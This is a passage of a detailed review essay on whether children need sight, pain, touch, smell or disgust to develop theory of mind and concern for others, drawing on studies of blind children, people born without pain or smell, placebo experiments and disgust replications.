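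Earlier studies reported that blind children's theory of mind was delayed by four to seven years. In *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023) attribute these figures to poor methods. Some researchers failed to screen for other disabilities, and some used objects that blind children rarely handle. One of the more careful studies, by Brambring and Asbrock, tested 45 blind children with tasks based on sound and touch. In one task, a familiar song changed unexpectedly and the child had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear. Blind children reliably passed such tasks at about six and a half, compared with about five for sighted children.

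Richardson and colleagues read 20 stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged four to 11 and asked them why the characters acted as they did. The blind children answered 70% of the questions correctly and the sighted children 80%. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added a few sighted children from outside the age range. The blind children did not do significantly worse on questions about what a character could see. Their parents rated their everyday social understanding about as highly as other parents rated their own children's.

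Brain scans of 17 blind and 114 sighted children showed a larger difference. In sighted children, the mentalising regions responded most to stories about thoughts and feelings and least to stories about objects, but blind children showed no clear difference of this kind. When the researchers located the most responsive spots in each child separately, however, the two groups were similarly selective for thoughts over other social information. Richardson and colleagues conclude that sight helps theory of mind develop but is not necessary.

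Other researchers find no delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports ordinary performance on verbal tasks, but most of the children had some sight and many were old enough to have caught up. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that delays mainly affect children whose blindness has a neurological cause. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude such children and still found a delay, so brain damage probably doesn't fully explain it.

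Researchers can also test the importance of shared gaze by studying sighted children whose parents cannot return their gaze. *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents* (Wysocka, Haman and colleagues, 2026) compared such children with children of sighted parents and found no difference in their understanding of beliefs. But some children in the first group had only one parent with a visual impairment, and all of them could exchange looks with other people.

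### Why do so many blind children have an autism diagnosis?

Children with irreversible blindness are about 30 times as likely as sighted children to have an autism diagnosis, according to Reynolds and Culican (2023) in *Visual Autism*. A child with this diagnosis can still care about others. But if a lack of eye contact and shared gaze causes autism, visual signals matter more for social development than the results above suggest.

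Some of the excess autism among blind children probably comes from conditions that affect both the eyes and the brain. In a Swedish study that Reynolds and Culican describe, 70% of blind children whose optic nerve had not developed fully had autism, as did 58% of those whose retinas were damaged by premature birth and 36% of those with Leber's amaurosis, an inherited eye disease. If lack of sight were the only cause, these rates should be much closer. Another study found autism in 14 of 27 children blinded by complications of premature birth, which can also injure the brain, but in only two of 14 with inherited retinal disease.

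Yet even two in 14 is high. At the rate of 2.2% that Reynolds and Culican give for all children, a group of 14 would include two or more autistic children only about 4% of the time. In two further studies of blind children with no other known impairment or neurological damage, four of 17 and five of 24 met the criteria for autism.

The diagnostic criteria for autism may be part of the problem. Many blind children repeat other people's phrases, play in restricted ways and make repetitive movements. Clinicians call these habits "blindisms" when they attribute them to the lack of sight, but in a sighted child the same habits count towards an autism diagnosis. Speaking without eye contact counts too, though it is meaningless as a symptom in a child who can't see. Researchers have adapted a standard autism assessment for children with poor sight, but they have no standard measure of joint attention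 that works without vision. An exploratory study suggests that joint attention develops later and differently in visually impaired children, and some researchers treat that delay as another sign of autism.

Reported rates of autism in visually impaired children depend heavily on how reliable the diagnosis is. In one study, 2.8% of 214 children whose impairment came from the brain were diagnosed with autism, compared with 8.4% of 59 whose impairment came from the eyes. If brain damage explained the autism, the first group should have had the higher rate. But the diagnosis was considered reliable only in the first group, because the effects of poor sight looked too much like autism in the second.

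Reynolds and Culican also report a pilot study of 24 children who had surgery to correct their eyesight. A month later, their scores on a questionnaire about autism-related social difficulties had improved by a median of 15 points. The study had no control group, so hopeful expectations could explain some of the change. If the improvement is real, the questionnaire was partly measuring how well the children could see.

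Blindness may therefore raise the chance of autism somewhat, though nobody has separated its effect from those of shared causes and unsuitable tests. Blindness alone isn't enough to cause autism, since 32 of the 41 children in the two studies of those without other known impairments did not meet the criteria, although none of them had grown up with eye contact.

### Sharing feelings and caring

A child can pass false-belief tasks without caring how other people feel. *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar* (Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler, 2023) comes closer to testing concern. Its participants were 27 sighted adults and 29 with severe visual impairments, of whom 19 had been impaired since birth and 14 were totally blind. Each person listened to 40 short stories in which actors played sighted or visually impaired people talking about their lives. Some stories were neutral, about hobbies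 or work, and others were about illness or loss. After each story, listeners rated their own mood from −3 to +3 and answered a question about what they had heard.

The sad stories affected both sighted and visually impaired listeners. The average rating was −1.35 after a sad story and 0.81 after a neutral one, and neither the listener's sight nor the narrator's made a systematic difference. Listeners were no more affected by narrators whose sight resembled their own. The results were the same when Landmann and colleagues limited the visually impaired group to people impaired since birth.

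Visually impaired listeners understood the stories slightly less well, answering 73% of the questions correctly compared with 78% for sighted listeners. The gap was clearest for neutral stories told by sighted narrators. These stories often concerned particular jobs or hobbies, so visually impaired listeners may have lacked background knowledge that stories about loss or failure don't require.

The results count against a strict simulation theory, which says that people share a feeling by recalling the same event in their own lives. They don't rule out a more flexible version, because a blind listener who has never driven a car still knows what guilt feels like after an accident.

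However, the mood ratings measure vicarious responses, not empathic concern. People may also report feeling bad because they think they should, and an average over 19 people could hide one or two who felt nothing.

None of these experiments tested whether blind people help others, or whether they distinguish moral wrongs such as hitting from breaches of convention such as wearing pajamas to school. Richardson and colleagues did ask blind children about blame and lying, but they combined those answers with answers about beliefs and desires. The experimental evidence is therefore much better for understanding others than for moral judgment, and it is most limited for moral concern and conduct.

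Some people who have never seen a face are devoted friends and parents, so visual signals aren't strictly necessary for concern for others. Experiments could show whether concern fails more often without sight, or takes longer to develop, as false-belief understanding does.

### What can replace sight?

Voices can carry much of the emotional information that sighted people get from faces. In the study by Landmann and colleagues, recordings of 10 to 15 seconds changed listeners' moods. The narrators sounded upset and also described upsetting events, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of words.

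Touch is available from birth, and it may be more rewarding for blind people than for sighted people. *Embodied language of emotions* (Giraud, Marelli and Nava, 2023) cites studies in which blind people rated gentle touch as more pleasant than sighted people did. Other studies it cites found that blind people were better at sensing their own heartbeat and at identifying emotions from body odour, and that people blind from birth were more sensitive to pain. Congenital blindness removes visual signals but may strengthen others, so comparing the social development of blind and sighted people cannot isolate the effect of lacking sight.

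For older children, language seems to be the most important substitute for sight. Giraud and colleagues asked 31 sighted people and 95 people with visual impairments, including 31 who were blind from birth, where in the body they feel emotions such as fear. They compared the answers with a computer model of how often Italian texts associate each emotion with each body part. The answers of people blind from birth matched the model especially closely, which suggests that these people relied more on what others say about emotions.

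Lack of access to language also impairs mentalising for longer than blindness does. Richardson and colleagues point to deaf children born to parents who did not know sign language. These children are late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that use no words. Deaf adults who still lack a full sign language continue to have difficulty but improve as they gain access to one. Blind children usually hear conversation from the start, and their delay largely disappears by about age 11.

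Before a blind child can understand speech, she has to learn about other people mostly through voice and touch, which requires someone to talk to her and hold her. Reynolds and Culican note that autism-like traits are also common among children neglected in orphanages. Most of those children could presumably see faces, but few people responded to them.

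## Must one have felt pain to care about another's pain?

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but they may not notice that a drink is burning their tongue, according to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*. Young children with the condition often bite their own fingers and mouths, and many burn themselves repeatedly. If people understand another's pain by replaying their own, as strict simulation theorists believe, these children should grow up unmoved by other people's injuries. In Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, the hero is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon.

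### Rating other people's injuries

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 people with the condition to a larger control group. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the researchers first pricked, pinched and pressed the patients' skin and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C. None of the patients winced, pulled away or reported discomfort.

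In one task, participants read about situations such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls'. The patients had apparently learned from other people what hurts and how much. In another task, participants judged pain from facial expressions, and the patients did about as well as the controls.

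The patients and controls watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar or a boxer badly straining an ankle. The clips did not show the injured people's faces or include their cries. The patients rated the pain lower than the controls did, their ratings varied more from person to person, and they reported less unpleasant emotion. They may have been less upset simply because they thought the falls hurt less. They had to judge the pain from what they had seen and heard of other people's falls, without the rough sense of it that most people have from hurting themselves in falls.

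The patients and controls scored similarly on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but Danziger and colleagues found no such link among controls. They suggest that people who have never felt pain need enough empathy to make up for the missing experience. This result is tentative because the study had only 12 patients. With a group that small, a measured correlation of 0.7, for example, would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

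*The Anatomy of Suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016) says that people with the condition have blunted responses to others' pain. In the 2006 study, their responses were blunted only for the silent accidents. Injured people usually cry out or grimace, so the patients would probably underestimate pain less often in everyday life than in that task.

### What brain scans add

Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009) then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls. Participants saw body parts in painful situations and faces in pain, and tried to imagine how the person felt. According to Shock MD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, where simulation theorists think observers reproduce another's pain.

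These regions responded in both groups. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that this result challenges "mirror matching", the idea that seeing pain automatically activates the observer's own pain circuits. The researchers propose that the regions respond to how upsetting the sight is.

However, stronger activity in these regions went with greater bodily arousal only in the controls. Patients with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. The patients may have worked out what the injured person felt by thinking about it, while the controls reacted more with their bodies.

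Another experiment casts doubt on whether activity in the insula and cingulate cortex indicates pain. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people who feel no pain because of faults in the gene *SCN9A*, and four controls. They pressed a tip 0.2 mm wide into the back of each person's hand 24 times. The two groups rated the sensation about equally strong, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The controls also rated it as painful, at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free people felt no pain. Yet the "pain matrix", the set of brain regions that usually respond to painful stimuli, was active in everyone. With only two pain-free people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in brain activity between the groups, but it shows that these regions can respond without pain.

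The reverse also seems possible. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain but still felt pain and suffered from it, sometimes excessively.

These findings weaken the brain-scan evidence for simulation. They also weaken any argument that pain-insensitive people must share others' pain because their scans look normal, since the scans may show only that an injury draws their attention. The patients' ratings and questionnaire answers are better evidence that they recognise others' pain and are affected by it, though neither study tested whether they help people who are hurt.

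### A woman born without touch

Most people in these studies could still feel touch, such as a hug. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old woman, Kim, who has never felt touch, temperature or pain on the surface of her body. When she was 38, the researchers touched her face and body with a fine filament, a sharp point and a cold probe while her eyes were closed, and she noticed none of them. In a school cookery class, she once held a pizza pan straight from the oven and discovered the burn only when she saw blisters hours later.

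Kim also lacks a normal sense of taste. At 35 she said she did not know what "sweet" and "salty" meant, and at 40 she correctly identified only one of 16 flavoured strips. Her sense of smell is weak, but her sight, hearing and balance are normal.

Kim has therefore had little or no access to several of the simplest innate rewards and punishments, including sweet tastes, gentle stroking and the pain of a burn. She was also fed through a tube for about the first six months of her life. If babies come to like people because people bring tasty milk and warm skin, Kim had very little to learn from. Yet a doctor who examined her at seven months described her as "socially responsive". Her case is some evidence against the version of shard theory in which smiles become rewarding only because they accompany food and warmth, but it does not rule that version out, since she may have enjoyed a full stomach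 or the motion of being carried.

Kim has a law degree and works in legal research. When she was 44, the researchers assessed her over two visits of two days each, using examiners of different ages, sexes and personalities. She got on easily with them and asked about their thoughts and feelings. She could describe her own emotions and recognise other people's, and an assessment for autism did not support a diagnosis. As a young child she had trouble making friends because, she said, "typical kids" did not want to associate with her. She made friends in high school and college and is still in touch with them. When she talked about love and disappointment in her relationships, she sometimes smiled or cried.

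Kim fared better than animal experiments might have suggested. Baby monkeys that could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them made repetitive movements and played little, and isolated females later became poor mothers. In rats separated from their mothers, brushing largely reversed the effects on growth and stress, but moving the pups around did not. Mason and colleagues point out that Kim's parents could feel her even though she could not feel them. They loved her from the start and fought for her care, and she could see their faces and hear their voices. The isolated monkeys had lost their mothers' care as well as touch.

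Mason and colleagues call Kim "solo but conclusive evidence" that touch, pain and taste are not necessary for social and emotional development. A single case can be conclusive only if the signals really are missing. But Kim feels some contact inside her mouth, gags when something touches the back of her throat, and occasionally reacts strongly to a taste. She also has rare internal sensations, which she finds unpleasant and frightening. So she has had some unpleasant bodily signals, though far fewer than most people.

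One case cannot show how often children like Kim would do well, especially with less devoted parents or without her above-average intelligence. The researchers did not test her moral judgment, her reaction to someone else's injury or her willingness to help, so the evidence that she cares about others comes from her friendships, her family's reports and the examiners' impressions.

### Temporary pain relief

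Researchers can also dull pain in people who have felt it all their lives. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a dummy pill, without knowing which, and then heard blasts of loud noise. Those who took the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would be less unpleasant for someone else, and reported less distress and empathic concern about other people who had to hear it.

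The drug may dull emotions in general, which would weaken this evidence for simulation. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) found that it also reduces people's ability to share in others' happiness. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which it weakened reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

Placebos provide better evidence of a specific link between feeling pain and empathising with it. When people believe that an inert pill is a strong painkiller, they often feel less pain, partly because the brain releases its own opioids. Banwinkler and colleagues summarise studies in which such a pill also reduced empathy for others' pain. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, then increased both people's own pain and their empathy for pain again. In another study, a placebo also reduced empathy for unpleasant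 touch, but blocking opioids reversed only its effect on empathy for pain. These results suggest that, in ordinary adults, feeling pain and empathising with it involve some of the same brain chemistry.

Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, tested whether a placebo painkiller makes people less willing to help someone in pain. They gave 45 adults an inert pill, which a supposed doctor described as a powerful painkiller, and compared them with 45 adults who took nothing. Each participant believed that another person was about to receive six painful shocks, and could spare that person one to five of them by squeezing a handgrip hard enough. Over 75 choices, the placebo group squeezed less hard when they helped, and helped less often when doing so would spare the fewest shocks.

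But the placebo group did not show the lower empathy that earlier studies had found. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the drop in helping to participants finding the other person's pain less unpleasant, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the groups did not differ in empathy. The control group also took no pill, so the study cannot separate the effect of pain relief from other effects of taking something described as a strong drug.

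Other placebo experiments conflict too. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 people had a fake painkilling gel put on one hand. The gel reduced pain in that hand, but they felt no less empathy for people with injuries to the same hand. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that a placebo weakened the posterior insula's response to others' pain, but they had selected participants who responded well to placebos.

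Hypnosis has produced a larger change in brain activity. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, scanned 17 people in their normal state and after an anaesthetist had used hypnosis to numb their right hand. Some had the normal scans first and others the hypnosis. Hypnosis raised the temperature they called painful by about 1.3 °C. In their normal state, photographs of hands in painful situations produced more activity in the insula and amygdala than photographs of hands in painless ones, but under hypnosis the researchers could not detect a difference. The participants' brains still responded to unusual pictures under hypnosis, so they had not simply become drowsy. However, they did not rate their feelings in the scanner, so the experiment does not show whether they cared any less.

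Ordinary painkiller use shows little sign of making people less caring. Banwinkler and colleagues surveyed 940 adults and found no link between how often they took painkillers and their empathy or helpfulness. People who were quicker to take painkillers reported slightly less empathic concern and helping, but this could reflect their personality more than the drugs. Few participants were heavy users, and the average was about one painkiller every two weeks.

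### Why lifelong insensitivity may be different

Placebos and congenital insensitivity reduce pain at different stages. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos barely affected a pattern of brain activity that tracks incoming pain signals. Placebos seem to work mostly by changing what the brain does with those signals, and the same change could easily affect how people respond to others' pain. In most people with congenital insensitivity, the fault is in the nerves that carry pain signals from the body, so the brain circuits that make an event frightening or upsetting can still work.

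People who have never felt pain have also had years to learn about it by watching people wince, hearing them complain and asking them what hurts. An adult who has always used her own pain as a guide cannot learn all this in the hour after taking a pill. Braboszcz and colleagues likewise suggest that people with lifelong insensitivity may rely more on deliberate perspective-taking, or that their brains may have developed differently.

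People who lose sensation as adults are an intermediate case, but chronic pain can make their empathy scores hard to interpret. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy controls on empathic concern and perspective-taking. Many people with such injuries have chronic pain, which the paper also links to reduced empathy, so the lower scores can't be attributed to lost sensation alone.

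The studies that temporarily reduced pain therefore suggest that adults who can feel pain respond to other people's pain using some of the same brain processes they use to feel their own. The cases of lifelong insensitivity suggest that people who cannot feel pain can learn to respond in another way.

### People who feel others' pain in their own bodies

As many as a quarter of people say that they feel pain when they see someone else in pain, according to Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*. Participants received shocks in a scanner and saw signals that the experimenter was supposedly receiving them too. A computer program was less accurate at telling from the scans who was getting the shock for participants who report feeling others' pain. Simulation may therefore describe some people better than others. Since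 roughly three-quarters of people do not report such feelings, consciously feeling another's pain can hardly be necessary for caring about it.

Feeling another's pain on one's own body may still make people more generous. *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 women who said they feel others' pain on their own bodies with 18 who said they do not. Each woman watched videos of someone apparently receiving electric shocks or being hit on the hand with a belt. In each of 60 rounds, she had six credits, worth a little real money, and could give up any number of them to make the next shock or blow less painful. The women who reported feeling others' pain gave up 3.3 credits on average, and the others gave up 1.9. The first group also increased their donations more steeply as the victim's pain grew.

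The researchers asked about these experiences only after the donation task, so women who had just been generous may have been more likely to say they feel others' pain. When the researchers instead grouped participants by a detailed questionnaire, the difference was smaller and the evidence for it weak. They had also recruited seven participants from an earlier study, in which people who feel others' sensations had given more money to a stranger. Even if the difference is real, the women who did not feel the victim's pain still gave up almost a third of their credits to reduce it.

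### Physical pain and suffering

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can still feel grief, fear and loneliness, so the studies above show at most that people can learn to care without *physical* pain. Danziger and his colleagues suggest that the patients may have used their experience of emotional pain to understand the injuries they saw.

Dolor's *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) reproduces a case report that makes this plausible. A 32-year-old shop assistant had broken bones, burned herself on a radiator and given birth twice, all without pain or anaesthetic. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she developed a headache, the only physical pain she had ever felt. It felt like an enormous weight on her head, kept her from concentrating at work and took two weeks to disappear. The researchers considered whether she was using words for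 pain to describe her grief, but her doctor's notes from the time described a typical tension headache.

Other people with the condition have reported headaches, and Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Case Report*, describe a woman who developed signs of nerve pain after breaking her pelvis. Someone diagnosed with insensitivity to pain may therefore still have felt some.

Kim has suffered too. She fears that her appendix could burst without her noticing, and she is hurt and angry when strangers assume she is unintelligent. Zaki and colleagues divide the pain of hitting one's hand with a hammer into ten components, including its location, its intensity, the bad feeling, the shift of attention and the urge to make it stop. Kim cannot feel an injury to her hand, but her fear about her appendix includes at least the bad feeling and the urge to do something about it.

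None of these studies, then, tests whether someone who had never suffered at all could come to care about others. A simulation theorist can reasonably argue that people who have never felt pain draw on grief or fear when they see someone hurt. This would also explain the pattern in the 2006 study. Someone who knows what it is like to feel terrible may be able to recognise a face in pain, but cannot judge from that how much it hurts to fall from a gymnastics bar. Byrnes's theory predicts much the same. The evidence from pain insensitivity therefore counts against the strict version of simulation, but it does not favour Byrnes over a more flexible version.

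## Does moral learning need smell or disgust?

Mice depend on smell for much of their social life. Males that cannot smell rarely mate or fight, and mothers that cannot smell often neglect their pups. Newborn rabbits need smell to find a nipple and have almost no chance of surviving without it, as *Learning about the Functions of the Olfactory System* points out. If human babies relied on smell this heavily, a child born without it might never form the early bonds that seem to help people come to care about others.

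*Human olfactory dysfunction* reports that babies can detect their mother's odour a few hours after birth, and that this helps guide them to her breast. *Congenital Anosmia and Facial Emotion Recognition* (Drummond, Makdani and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory that a mother's smell also directs her baby's attention to faces, and so helps social learning begin. The paper also cites experiments in which the body odour of frightened people made adults more likely to see fear in an ambiguous face.

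Disgust is another reason to study smell. Some psychologists think moral condemnation grew out of disgust at rotten food and filth, and smells are among the strongest triggers of that disgust. If these psychologists are right, a child who has never smelled anything foul might find it harder to see wrongdoing as disgusting.

### Growing up without smell

For *Learning about the Functions of the Olfactory System*, Ilona Croy and colleagues gave questionnaires to 32 adults with isolated congenital anosmia and 36 adults with an ordinary sense of smell. The patients could not remember ever smelling anything and showed no sense of smell on any test. Their brain scans showed no detectable olfactory bulbs, which receive signals from the nose.

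The patients' close relationships looked much like those of the controls. As babies, 25 of the 32 patients had been breastfed, compared with 29 of the 35 controls who answered the question. As adults, the patients did not differ significantly from the controls in how securely attached they felt to their mothers and partners, or in how satisfied they were with their relationships. Twenty patients were married or engaged, compared with 17 of the 36 controls.

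The patients did report more social insecurity, averaging 2.2 on a four-point scale compared with 1.5 for controls. But the scale had only three items: trouble making contact with people, worry about one's own body odour, and avoidance of eating with others. People who cannot smell themselves have a practical reason to worry about body odour, so a high score need not mean that they understand others poorly or care less about them. The patients also had more depressive symptoms, averaging 10.5 points compared with 4.6, but scores below 11 on that questionnaire indicate no depression, according to Schienle, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Personality Traits in Olfactory Dysfunction*.

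The patients had also had fewer sexual partners, 3.3 on average compared with 6.2. A reanalysis of the same data, *Men without a sense of smell* (2013), found that the ten men without smell had far fewer sexual relationships and the 22 women felt less secure about their partners. But Croy and colleagues made more than 20 comparisons, and the difference in sexual partners only just reached statistical significance, so it could easily be a coincidence. Splitting the 32 patients by sex makes chance findings even more likely.

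In another study, people with congenital anosmia remembered receiving less care from their mothers than controls did. *Human olfactory dysfunction* cautions that the participants were highly selected and that their memories may be inaccurate. If the memories are accurate, some of the patients' insecurity could come from how their parents treated them.

Two studies have tested whether people born without smell can recognise emotions in faces. Drummond and colleagues showed volunteers a neutral face that changed over 20 seconds into an angry, disgusted, frightened, happy or sad one. The analysis included 26 people with congenital anosmia and 22 controls. Those with anosmia were as accurate as the controls and recognised the emotions slightly earlier, with the clearest advantage for anger and disgust. In *Congenital anosmia and emotion recognition*, Lemogne, Smadja and colleagues (2015) found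 that 17 people with the condition took longer than controls but made fewer mistakes about fear and disgust.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether people without a sense of smell are faster or more careful, but neither found them worse overall at reading faces. Drummond and colleagues suggest that anosmic people learn to watch others closely because they rely on them for warnings. Someone who cannot tell whether milk has gone off, for example, can watch a housemate sniff it. But the anosmic volunteers came from a Facebook group for people with the condition and may have been unusually motivated to do well.

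No published study appears to have tested moral judgment, empathic concern or helping in people born without a sense of smell. They have ordinary relationships, so a severe lack of concern for others is unlikely to be a general effect of the condition. But this does not show whether they judge wrongs differently or help less often than other people do.

Studies of people with anosmia cannot settle whether moral learning needs disgust either, because people who can't smell can still be disgusted by what they see, taste or imagine. Schienle and colleagues describe a survey in which men with little or no sense of smell reported slightly less disgust at spoiled food than other men, but more disgust at poor hygiene. Most of the evidence about disgust and morality comes from experiments on people who can smell.

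### Does disgust make people condemn wrongdoing?

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes two accounts of how disgust might have acquired a moral role. In the first, disgust began as the reflex that makes a baby gape and spit out something bitter, which protects against poison, and evolution later extended it to filth and then to people who behave badly. In the second, disgust evolved to keep people away from germs, and acts that bring disease to mind came to seem immoral.

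Both accounts could explain why people condemn some acts that hurt nobody. In a well-known study, many participants considered it immoral for a man to have sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. This result was a problem for Turiel's view that people identify moral wrongs by the harm they do.

But disgust could follow a moral judgment instead of causing it. People who have just read about wrongdoing are more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift. People who receive an unfair offer in a money game wrinkle their noses and raise their upper lips. In everyday English, though, "disgusting" can also mean "infuriating", and a wrinkled nose may be a way to show disapproval. Even if the disgust is real, these experiments do not show that anyone needs it to recognise a wrong.

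A better test is to disgust people with something irrelevant and see whether they judge moral wrongs more harshly. Several early experiments with foul smells and other triggers suggested that they do. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who gives disgust a central role in moral judgment, had 57 people drink either a bitter herbal drink, a sweet fruit punch or water. They then asked them how wrong it was to, for example, eat one's dead dog, shoplift or take bribes. The bitter drink made judgments much harsher, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with water. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the bitter group would be harsher than one from the water group about 78% of the time.

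However, the published analysis included only 15 people in the bitter group and 21 in the water group, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 standard deviations. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 repetitions of the experiment, with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. The effects were smaller than in the original, and none was clearly different from zero. One further analysis found harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after the sweet drink. If disgust were responsible, the bitter drink should have produced harsher judgments than both.

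Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 studies that used various methods to disgust people. They found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which would make a disgusted person judge more harshly than a control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was largest for tastes and smells. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the overall effect disappeared (−0.01).

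A newer experiment also gives the theory little support. In *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students judged the same six acts three times, each time next to an open bottle that smelled of fish, strawberries or nothing (plain water). Three of the acts were cruel, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, and three were unclean, such as drinking urine. Disgust should have affected judgments of the unclean acts most, but the smells made no clear difference to how wrong these acts seemed. The students judged the cruel acts more harshly with the fish smell than with the strawberry smell, though neither smell differed clearly from water. The pleasant strawberry smell may have made some students more lenient.

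Li and colleagues also tested 93 children aged three to six, and detected effects of smell only in the 28 four-year-olds. On a scale from 1 to 4, these children rated cruel acts 3.58 on average with the fish smell and 3.32 with water, and unclean acts 3.43 and 3.20. An effect found at age four but not at three or five could reflect a brief stage of development. It could also be chance, since each age group had only 26 to 39 children.

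People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined studies of more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in how harshly people judge. Strictness could also lead to disgust, since people with strict standards may pay more attention to unwashed bodies and uncollected dog mess, and so feel disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling, not just disgust, make more extreme judgments of many kinds. Disgust-sensitive people may therefore be strict partly because they react strongly in general.

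Disgust doesn't seem to change moral conduct much either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three experiments in which disgust had supposedly made people behave less ethically. None of the repeats, which had 1,239 participants in total, showed an effect.

These experiments show that a passing bad taste or smell has little or no effect on most adults' judgments, but not that a child could learn morality without ever having felt disgust. An adult's learned values could outlast the feelings that formed them, and none of the six conditions removes disgust from birth. The case for disgust having a moral role is also mostly about acts that seem unclean, so it gives little reason to think that a child needs disgust to care when a playmate gets hurt.

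Disgust may work against concern for others. *The influence of olfactory stimuli on social cognition, prejudice and emotions* describes a theory that people evolved to avoid signs of disease, and that this tendency can prejudice them against groups whose hygiene they think is different. A strong disgust signal might lead a learner to care about fewer people, as well as to condemn more acts.

### Losing pain and smell together

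The gene *SCN9A* codes for a channel that helps both pain-sensing nerve cells and smell cells in the nose fire. Many people with two faulty copies therefore lack both senses, so neither sense can make up for the loss of the other.

Khaled, Alzahayqa and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain*, examined an eight-year-old girl and her seven-year-old brother, who had each inherited two faulty copies of *SCN9A*. They describe both children as "mentally normal". Six other patients, who had the form of pain insensitivity that also prevents sweating, all had mild intellectual disability, so people with *SCN9A* faults are a better test.

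Researchers would still have to test each person's sense of smell. The paper's text describes only one of the two siblings as unable to smell, but its table of symptoms lists smell loss for both. Mckenzie and colleagues report that smell loss is common with *SCN9A* faults but that symptoms vary from patient to patient.

No published study appears to have examined social development, empathic concern or moral judgment in people who lack both pain and smell because of mutations in this gene. Khaled and colleagues were looking for mutations, so by "mentally normal" they probably meant only that the children had no intellectual disability. The closest evidence comes from Kim, but she also lacks touch and can still smell a little.

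Researchers could study the condition by comparing affected children with their unaffected siblings. The parents usually carry one faulty copy of the gene each and feel pain normally, and each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both faulty copies. Many affected children should therefore have unaffected siblings who grow up with the same parents and household rules. The two siblings in the study by Khaled and colleagues, for example, have a four-year-old brother without the condition. Researchers could ask the children in such families about pushing and pajamas, and watch what they do when somebody gets hurt. The comparison would be imperfect because parents may spend years warning the affected child about injuries and explaining what hurts, which could itself teach concern for others.

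## Must people be able to read their own emotions?

A man watches his sister cry, notices that his stomach has tightened, and decides he must be hungry. He may have had a vicarious response to her distress without recognising it, which can easily happen to someone with high levels of alexithymia. If people have to identify a feeling before they can use it to understand someone else, he will be slow to realise that she needs comfort. If having the feeling is enough, the tight stomach could still make him want her to stop crying, and he would struggle only when asked how he felt.

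### Measuring alexithymia

Most researchers measure alexithymia with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, so totals run from 20 to 100. Seven statements are about identifying feelings, five are about describing them to others, and eight are about the habit of attending to outward events, which researchers call externally oriented thinking. Luminet and Nielson point out that two people can get the same total for different reasons.

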